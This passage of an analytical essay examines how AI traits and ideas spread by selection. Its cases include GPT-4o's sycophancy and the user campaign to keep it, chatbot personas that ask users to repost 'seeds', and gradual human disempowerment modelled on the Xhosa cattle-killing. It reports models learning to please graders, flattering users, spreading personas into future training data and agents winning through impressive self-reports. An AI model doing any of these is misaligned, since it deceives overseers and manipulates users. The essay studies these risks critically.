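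This evidence weakens one of Boudry and Friederich's replies. They answer the objection that a clever AI might pretend to be tame by arguing that only an already selfish AI would have a reason to pretend. But a system that isn't selfish to begin with can learn to look good to its grader simply because doing so scored well. Such a system would still be far from seeking power, and developers who noticed the behavior could change the grader.

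Developers can also use training to select for good traits. OpenAI rewarded models for qualities such as truthfulness and accepting correction in realistic situations, and the models' behaviour improved on a range of other tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on one small open model but got much weaker results on others. They suspect that their training data wasn't good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve. Selecting for good traits therefore works at least sometimes, but the same method may not work for every model.

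### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI's GPT-4o is the best-known case of users affecting which traits survive. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update within days because it had made the model excessively flattering. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used in training, and later said this might have weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. OpenAI had not intended to make the model flattering, so this was unconscious selection, and the company corrected it quickly, as a breeder can.

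When OpenAI launched GPT-5 that August, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some describing the old model as a friend, and OpenAI brought it back for paying customers within days. It also promised to make GPT-5 warmer. In February 2026 it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

The campaign kept GPT-4o available for another six months, but its effect on GPT-5 may matter more for selection. If developers build a model's trait into its successor, the trait can outlive the model, whether or not the model wanted to survive.

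It is hard to tell how strong the attachment was or how many people felt it. People who protest online are not typical users, and some simply had work that depended on the model's style. The 0.1% figure, on the other hand, understates how many people would have chosen GPT-4o, because most used ChatGPT for free and could not select it. The campaign also does not show that the model manipulated anyone, since people campaign for cancelled television series too.

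### Personas that ask people to repost them

Users can also spread a persona, the character a chatbot adopts in conversation, without any developer's help. Adele Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, examined many Reddit accounts and described a pattern that became common in the spring of 2025, mostly with GPT-4o. After long conversations, a chatbot would present itself as an awakened being, often with a fascination for spirals. Its user would then post its writings online. Some contained prompts, which Lopez calls seeds, for bringing out a similar persona in other people's chats. Others seemed meant to end up in the training data of future models.

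Versions of the persona differ, and a seed can pass on some of a version's character. A version that persuades more people to post its seed should therefore become more common, so selection could favour persuasive personas even if no persona planned to spread.

Lopez's evidence shows that such posts exist and resemble one another, but not that selection shaped them. She looked for these cases, so they can't be used to estimate what share of users had the experience. Chats with the same model could also produce similar personas independently, much as people independently tidy up a drawing of a star. In that case the model would be a cultural attractor, and the seeds might have very little effect. Some users may also have asked for a mystical character and wanted an audience for it.

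Researchers could separate these explanations by giving new chats a real seed, a seed without its request to share, or an ordinary prompt about spirituality, then comparing the personas that appear and how often volunteers want to post them. GPT-4o's retirement offers another test. If the old seeds now produce recognisable versions of the old personas on other models, the text carries much of the inheritance. If the personas have mostly disappeared, GPT-4o itself was probably the main cause.

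### Copying the best agent at once

A successful method could spread much faster among AI agents than among people. A person has to notice that someone else is doing well, work out what to imitate, and perhaps practise for months. The knot in the earlier example, with its 20% advantage, would take 38 rounds to spread from one fisherman in a thousand to half of them. An operator who finds that one AI agent in a thousand does a job best can immediately replace the other 999 with copies of it.

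Over many rounds, a population of agents could accumulate methods that no single agent could have designed, as people accumulated the steps for making a bow. People did this while individual intelligence stayed about the same, whereas individual AI systems are also improving.

Instant copying has the same drawbacks for agents as for whole companies. Identical copies have no differences for selection to act on, and the best performer may only have been lucky. If 1,000 equally good agents each try ten tasks, with a 50% chance of success at each, there is a 62% chance that at least one succeeds at all ten.

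The main thing to prevent is agents getting more copies by persuading people or gaining influence rather than by doing useful work. If managers decide which agents to keep by reading the agents' own reports, for example, selection will favour agents that write impressive reports. Checking the work directly, preferably on tasks the agents have not seen before, would reduce this advantage. Operators also need to know how one agent's behaviour reaches another, whether through training data or web pages, and which cues make an agent more likely to imitate what it finds. They could measure this before letting large numbers of agents learn from one another.

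## Could culture carried by machines turn against human interests?

Ideas have so far needed people to remember them, repeat them or act on them, but AI agents that learn from one another could pass ideas along without people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that culture has stayed tolerable for people partly because it needed living human carriers, and that AI may remove this need. The paper makes similar arguments about economies, which have needed human workers, and states, which have needed taxpayers and soldiers.

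### What used to limit the harm

On this account, useful practices such as crafts, money and ways of settling disputes spread partly because they helped communities thrive. Harmful practices could spread too, by exploiting people's weaknesses or by force, but a practice that badly damaged a community tended to disappear when the community lost out to others. People have also steered culture deliberately, through schools, public criticism and rules about what may be published.

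Kulveit and colleagues admit that this protection was far from perfect. Where it relied on groups replacing one another, as the New Guinea clans did, it must also have taken centuries to work. A harmful practice can ruin many lives much sooner, so something faster, such as carriers dying or changing their minds, must have limited quick disasters.

AI could change which ideas selection favours. When AI systems write, pass on and choose texts, an idea may spread because it is easy for machines to process, or because it benefits AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues see Sydney, the Bing chatbot's persona, as an early and mostly harmless example of such spread, because other companies' models could adopt the persona after a few lines of prompting.

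AI could also speed up cultural evolution, which might be harmful even if ideas still had to appeal to people. A system that tested thousands of versions of a conspiracy theory could find the most gripping one before anyone had learned to distrust it. People have taken decades to grow wary of spam, online propaganda and addictive apps.

Relative disempowerment, the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, resembles the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools let Indigenous artists make more elaborate work and reach more people, yet their cultures remain marginal in the states they live in. Human culture might likewise flourish while machines produced most of what there was to read and watch, and people had little say in how culture developed. In absolute disempowerment, culture would change too fast for people to understand, and some of it would actively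 harm them. People might become a resource in contests between ideologies, without being able to follow those contests.

### The Xhosa cattle-killing

In *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* (2026), Kulveit explains the danger by comparing ideas to germs. A germ that kills its hosts quickly has little time to infect others, which he thinks is partly why COVID spread so much more widely than Ebola. Ideas face a similar limit, since a cake recipe that killed cooks would not become popular. But a germ that lives mainly in one species can be very deadly to another species that it infects only occasionally, because its spread doesn't depend on those hosts. If ideas came to spread mainly among AI systems, they could harm people in the same way and still keep spreading.

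His example of an idea that reached the limit comes from the Xhosa, a people of what is now South Africa. In April 1856 a teenage girl called Nongqawuse began to report messages from the dead, who said that they would rise again and healthy new cattle would appear if the Xhosa killed all their cattle, destroyed their corn and stopped planting. In *The Central Beliefs of the Xhosa Cattle-Killing*, the historian J. B. Peires (1987) estimates that about 85% of men obeyed. Over 13 months the Xhosa killed some 400,000 cattle. About 40,000 people starved, at least as many left home to look for food, and the Xhosa lost almost all their remaining land to white settlers and to African clients of the colonial government.

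Earlier disasters had made the prophecy plausible. The Xhosa had just lost a war in which British troops burned their crops and seized their cattle, and a new governor was undermining their chiefs. Then lungsickness, a cattle disease that arrived by ship in 1853, killed as many as 100,000 animals, including 2,400 of one chief's 2,500. Many Xhosa saw the disease as a punishment for witchcraft, and some were slaughtering their herds before Nongqawuse made her prophecy.

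Peires (1986), in *'Soft' Believers and 'Hard' Unbelievers in the Xhosa Cattle-Killing*, found that cattle-killing followed the cattle disease almost everywhere the disease spread. The only chiefdom that refused entirely to kill its cattle was one whose herds the disease never reached. But almost all the Mfengu, allies of the colony whose losses reached 90% of their cattle or more, also refused, so the disease was not enough by itself to cause the killing.

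People also kept believing the prophecy after it had failed several times. Nongqawuse first promised the resurrection for mid-August 1856. When nothing happened, she and her uncle blamed the people who had kept their cattle, and believers tried to kill those herds too. The prophecy failed again in November, January and February, and the movement ended only after another failure in May 1857.

Kulveit says the belief destroyed its hosts and died with their community. Peires's account supports only part of this. More than nine million Xhosa live today, as a reader of the essay pointed out, and many believers survived the famine. The belief probably disappeared because it made promises that anyone could check. An ideology that promised rewards after death might have lasted longer. Selection acted partly within the community, since some unbelievers came through the famine well off and bought ploughs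 and wagons. The case is good evidence that a belief this destructive cannot last long among people but can do terrible damage first.

### How harmful can an idea be and still spread?

Biologists often measure a germ's success by how many new infections each infected host causes. *Do pathogens always evolve to be less virulent?* gives this as the rate of transmission divided by the rate at which hosts die or recover. A similar sum for ideas, offered here only as an illustration, is:

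spread = k√a / (c + a)

Here a is the harm to carriers, measured as the rate at which the idea removes them by killing or ruining them, and c is the rate at which they give it up for other reasons. Each carrier recruits k√a people a year. Recruitment rises with harm because carriers who give more of their time and money to an idea also do more work for it. The square root gives diminishing returns, so four times the harm brings only twice as many recruits a year.

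An idea spreads most when its harm, a, equals c. If k is 1 and c is 0.04, each carrier of an idea with a harm of 0.04 remains a carrier for 12.5 years on average and recruits 0.2 people a year, or 2.5 in total. At a harm of 1, each carrier recruits one person a year but remains a carrier for slightly less than a year on average. That gives 0.96 recruits per carrier, so the idea slowly dies out.

If machines also recruit people, they might bring in 2 more people per carrier however much the carriers suffer, perhaps because a recommender system promotes the idea regardless of harm. Or they might bring in 5a more per carrier, because the people an idea harms most give it the most money and computing power.

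| Harm (a) | People alone | Machines add 2 | Machines add 5a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 2.05 |
| 0.04 | 2.50 | 4.50 | 2.70 |
| 0.16 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 2.80 |
| 0.36 | 1.50 | 3.50 | 3.30 |
| 1.00 | 0.96 | 2.96 | 5.96 |

When machines add a fixed number, an idea still spreads best at a harm of 0.04, but the limit on harm is weaker. An idea with a harm of 1 now spreads, whereas without machines it would die out. When machines add 5a, there is no limit, because every increase in harm helps the idea spread.

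That last result depends on gifts that grow without end, and nobody has unlimited savings. Suppose instead that carriers support the machines only while they last, which brings in 5a recruits a year. The machines' part is then 5a/(c + a), and spread is greatest at a harm of about 0.23. This limit is nearly six times the old one. It would vanish only if people's gifts kept supporting the machines after they were gone, as an endowment does, and even then it would return once they had nothing left to give.

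The result also depends on the square root in the model. Visher, Evensen and colleagues (2021), in *The three Ts of virulence evolution during zoonotic emergence*, explain that if a germ's transmission rises in a straight line with the harm it does, it evolves to be as harmful as possible. *The virulence–transmission relationship in an obligate killer* adds that few studies have tested the shape of this curve, even for germs. For ideas, the shape is a guess, so the model can show the conditions under which Kulveit's argument holds, but not how likely they are.

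### Indifferent or hostile?

One reader of Kulveit's essay objected that its argument proves too much, since most of the world's ideas don't need Xhosa people to spread, yet those ideas have not evolved to wipe out the Xhosa. Another reader asked why ideas that no longer needed people would be hostile to them rather than indifferent.

When machines add a fixed number of recruits, the model produces indifference to harm. Raising the harm from 0.04 to 1 cuts an idea's spread by 62% when people alone carry it, by 34% when machines add 2 recruits, and by only 3% when they add 50. As machines add more recruits, selection against harmful ideas fades, but nothing favours an idea for being harmful. The objection therefore succeeds unless harming people helps an idea spread.

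Kulveit expects culture carried by machines to turn against human interests. He thinks ideas that convince people to pour resources into spreading them through AI are the most likely danger, not mass suicide. Such ideas could succeed only while people had resources worth taking, so the danger is greatest while people are still rich.

Culture can also harm people it doesn't need in order to spread. British settlers' ideas about land and empire could spread without the Xhosa adopting them, and those ideas helped deprive the Xhosa of most of their country.

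Research on germs gives no simple answer about how much a germ will harm a host it doesn't need. *Decomposing parasite fitness reveals the basis of specialization* describes one model in which the germ is harmless to such a host and others in which it can do far more harm than is useful even to itself. According to Visher and colleagues, viruses from bats tend to be deadlier to people than viruses from primates, probably because they evolved in bodies less like ours. *The ghost of hosts past* explains that when a germ uses several hosts, the harm it does tends towards a compromise that depends on how much each host contributes to its spread. If ideas behave similarly, people would gradually lose influence over them as people did a smaller share of the spreading.

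A closer comparison may be germs that survive outside any host. In *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, Cressler, McLeod and colleagues (2015) report that most models predict such germs will be more harmful. Smallpox, for instance, survives much longer outside the body than the milder cold viruses do. But viruses that infect bacteria showed the opposite pattern. Cressler and colleagues also warn that none of these predictions necessarily holds for germs that can also grow outside their hosts. AI systems rewrite ideas as well as store them, so they most resemble these germs, for which the predictions are least certain.

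### Would people let it happen?

Another reader of the essay, who lives in Belgium, doubted that culture alone could disempower anyone. He argued that if his labour became worthless, he would still have his savings, his vote and police who arrest thieves. AI systems or their owners might overthrow the government, he said, but people have worried about that for years, and it would not be gradual.

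Kulveit argues that property and votes don't protect people if an idea changes what they want to do with them: "If the Xhosa had voted, they would have voted to kill the cattle." In a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, instead pointed to past elites. English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet they mostly missed out on the new wealth, and kings who once held absolute power became figureheads. Duvenaud also imagined people coming to see it as "criminally decadent" to use an acre of land for a few human beings when it could support millions of virtual ones.

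These replies show that owners can lose their position without a coup, but not that they end up ruined. Duvenaud himself says that the aristocrats became only a little poorer, and that he has no conclusive argument that people would fail to keep a small share of the wealth. The Belgian reader is therefore right that ruin would have to come mainly through persuasion.

He also argued that wasting resources is a matter of degree. Suppose someone who hands a fortune to a machine cult achieves nothing with it, someone who spends it foolishly achieves 1, and someone who spends it wisely achieves 100. Moving from foolish to wise spending then gains 99 times as much as moving from the cult to foolish spending, so helping people choose well in general would matter more than saving them from cults. This is a good argument for comparing final results, but it leaves out that someone who spends foolishly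 this year can correct the mistake next year, while someone who has given everything away cannot.

Readers also complained that accounts of gradual disempowerment contain few concrete mechanisms. Kulveit replied with several. People might accept successionism, the belief that AI is humanity's rightful heir, and give AI systems their wealth. They might upload themselves, "merge" with AI in a way that leaves them puppets, or retire into machines that keep them blissfully happy. AI-mediated culture might gradually restrict people's freedom to protect them from harm, or proponents of an ideology might claim to have solved ethics and demand sacrifices for fairly arbitrary causes. Several of these need technology that doesn't exist yet. The others could happen sooner. The users who reposted chatbots' writings in 2025 are a small precedent, though it's uncertain how much of their behavior the chatbots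 caused.

A simpler objection rests on the fact that people still choose what to read and developers respond to them. Most companies now adjust their chatbots to prevent behaviour like Sydney's, so people are selecting against a pattern that machines reproduce easily. But choice doesn't guarantee benefit, as drink-driving shows, and choosing becomes harder when an assistant summarises the news or when opting out means missing what everyone else is discussing. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to needing a lawyer to deal with the courts.

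For now, machines depend on people as well. People build the chips, run the power stations and pay for both, so an idea that ruined enough people would also stop the machines that spread it. Kulveit's limit could disappear completely only in an economy that ran without people. The argument about culture therefore depends on the argument about the economy, at least for the worst outcomes.

### Where could a remedy act?

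Some remedies target the production of ideas. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenue and using some of the money to subsidise human work in important fields, which could include the arts. This would keep more human work in circulation, but machines could still spread harmful ideologies that people write.

Other remedies target what machines pass on. Developers can train a pattern out of a model, but only once they recognise it. Kulveit and colleagues point out that most tests of AI cover technical subjects, and they want tests of whether models can sway people's emotions, write persuasively or invent new ideologies. Such tests would be most useful before release, since people can't withdraw an idea once it has spread.

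AI delegates could also help people choose. Kulveit and colleagues propose delegates that would represent each person's interests and keep up with faster systems. A good delegate might filter out manipulation, but manipulation would be very effective if it came through a bad one.

Restricting AI systems' ownership of property, which they also suggest, targets the link between harming people and spreading an idea. If machines could not receive what people gave up, ruining people would no longer fund more copies of the idea. In the model, this replaces the last column of the table with the one before it. This looks like the most valuable of these measures, because it removes the only case in which selection favours harm. It would be easy to evade, though, since a company or church run by people could collect the money and spend it on AI.

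Any rule that gives up some of AI's benefits also disadvantages the country that adopts it, unless one of Assadi's three conditions holds. Kulveit and colleagues therefore see limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps, and write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

### Measuring human influence

Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, offers the most detailed proposal for culture. He defines memetic capture as a process in which AI agents gradually take over how communities produce, choose, pass on and argue about culture, until it no longer mainly serves people and they can no longer tell. Workers notice when they lose their jobs, but people whose values have changed may just feel that they want different things. Sahoo concludes that governments have to act before this happens, and he proposes an index of human influence to guide them:

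C-HII = w<sub>p</sub>π<sub>p</sub> + w<sub>s</sub>π<sub>s</sub> + w<sub>r</sub>π<sub>r</sub> + w<sub>d</sub>π<sub>d</sub>

C-HII stands for Cultural Human Influence Index. Each π runs from 0 to 1, and the weights w add up to 1:

- π<sub>p</sub> (production) is the share of people's attention that goes to works made mainly by people.
- π<sub>s</sub> (selection) is the share of decisions about what to show that people meaningfully oversee, with more weight on channels that reach more people.
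- π<sub>r</sub> (participation) is the share of people's social time that they spend with other people rather than with AI.
- π<sub>d</sub> (diversity) is how varied AI-made culture is compared with human-made culture, with a maximum of 1.

With equal weights and scores of 0.6, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.8, the index is 0.65. If the share of decisions about what to show that people oversee then fell from 0.3 to 0.1, the index would fall only to 0.60. Sahoo therefore wants a review whenever any one score drops by more than a set amount within a year, and the companies responsible would have to justify themselves. Gradual change could still escape this rule. With a limit of 5 percentage points, a score could fall by 4 points a year for a decade without triggering a review, although Sahoo also proposes fixed warning levels that might catch the decline.

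A harder problem is that the index measures who carries culture, not whether the culture is good for them. In 1856 people made, chose and discussed everything in Xhosa culture, so the first three scores would have been perfect. Sahoo could fairly answer that the index is meant to protect people's ability to correct their mistakes, and the Xhosa did eventually correct theirs. But the index would score an AI tutor and an AI cult leader the same if they took up equal amounts of people's time.

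### Who decides which changes are bad?

Somebody therefore has to judge the changes the index detects. Sahoo would give this job to assemblies of citizens chosen by lot, with guaranteed places for cultural minorities. Their decisions would bind regulators, and new kinds of cultural AI would need approval before release. An international body would coordinate the rules. He admits that organised interests could capture the assemblies, and that asking what a community values may entrench values its members still dispute. A community might freely choose a culture made largely by AI. Sahoo thinks governments would have to respect that choice while keeping it reversible, and he concedes that this tension has no clean solution.

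Kulveit and colleagues warn that a government that decides which cultural changes are acceptable gains great power over how its citizens understand the world, including how they judge the government. Giving citizens more control over the state doesn't solve this, because if a harmful idea persuaded them, it would then guide the state as well.

The Xhosa case shows how hard it is to find a good judge. An assembly chosen by lot in 1856 would almost certainly have had a majority of believers. Colonial officials opposed the cattle-killing and were right that the prophecy was false, but they were dismantling Xhosa society and had their own reasons for wanting obedience.

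Rules that protect people who refuse to join in require less judgement, because officials don't have to decide which ideas are harmful. For example, a government could guarantee access to public services without an AI intermediary, or impose a waiting period before anyone signs over most of their property. These rules would not stop a determined majority from ruining itself, but they would make it easier for a minority to keep what it owns.
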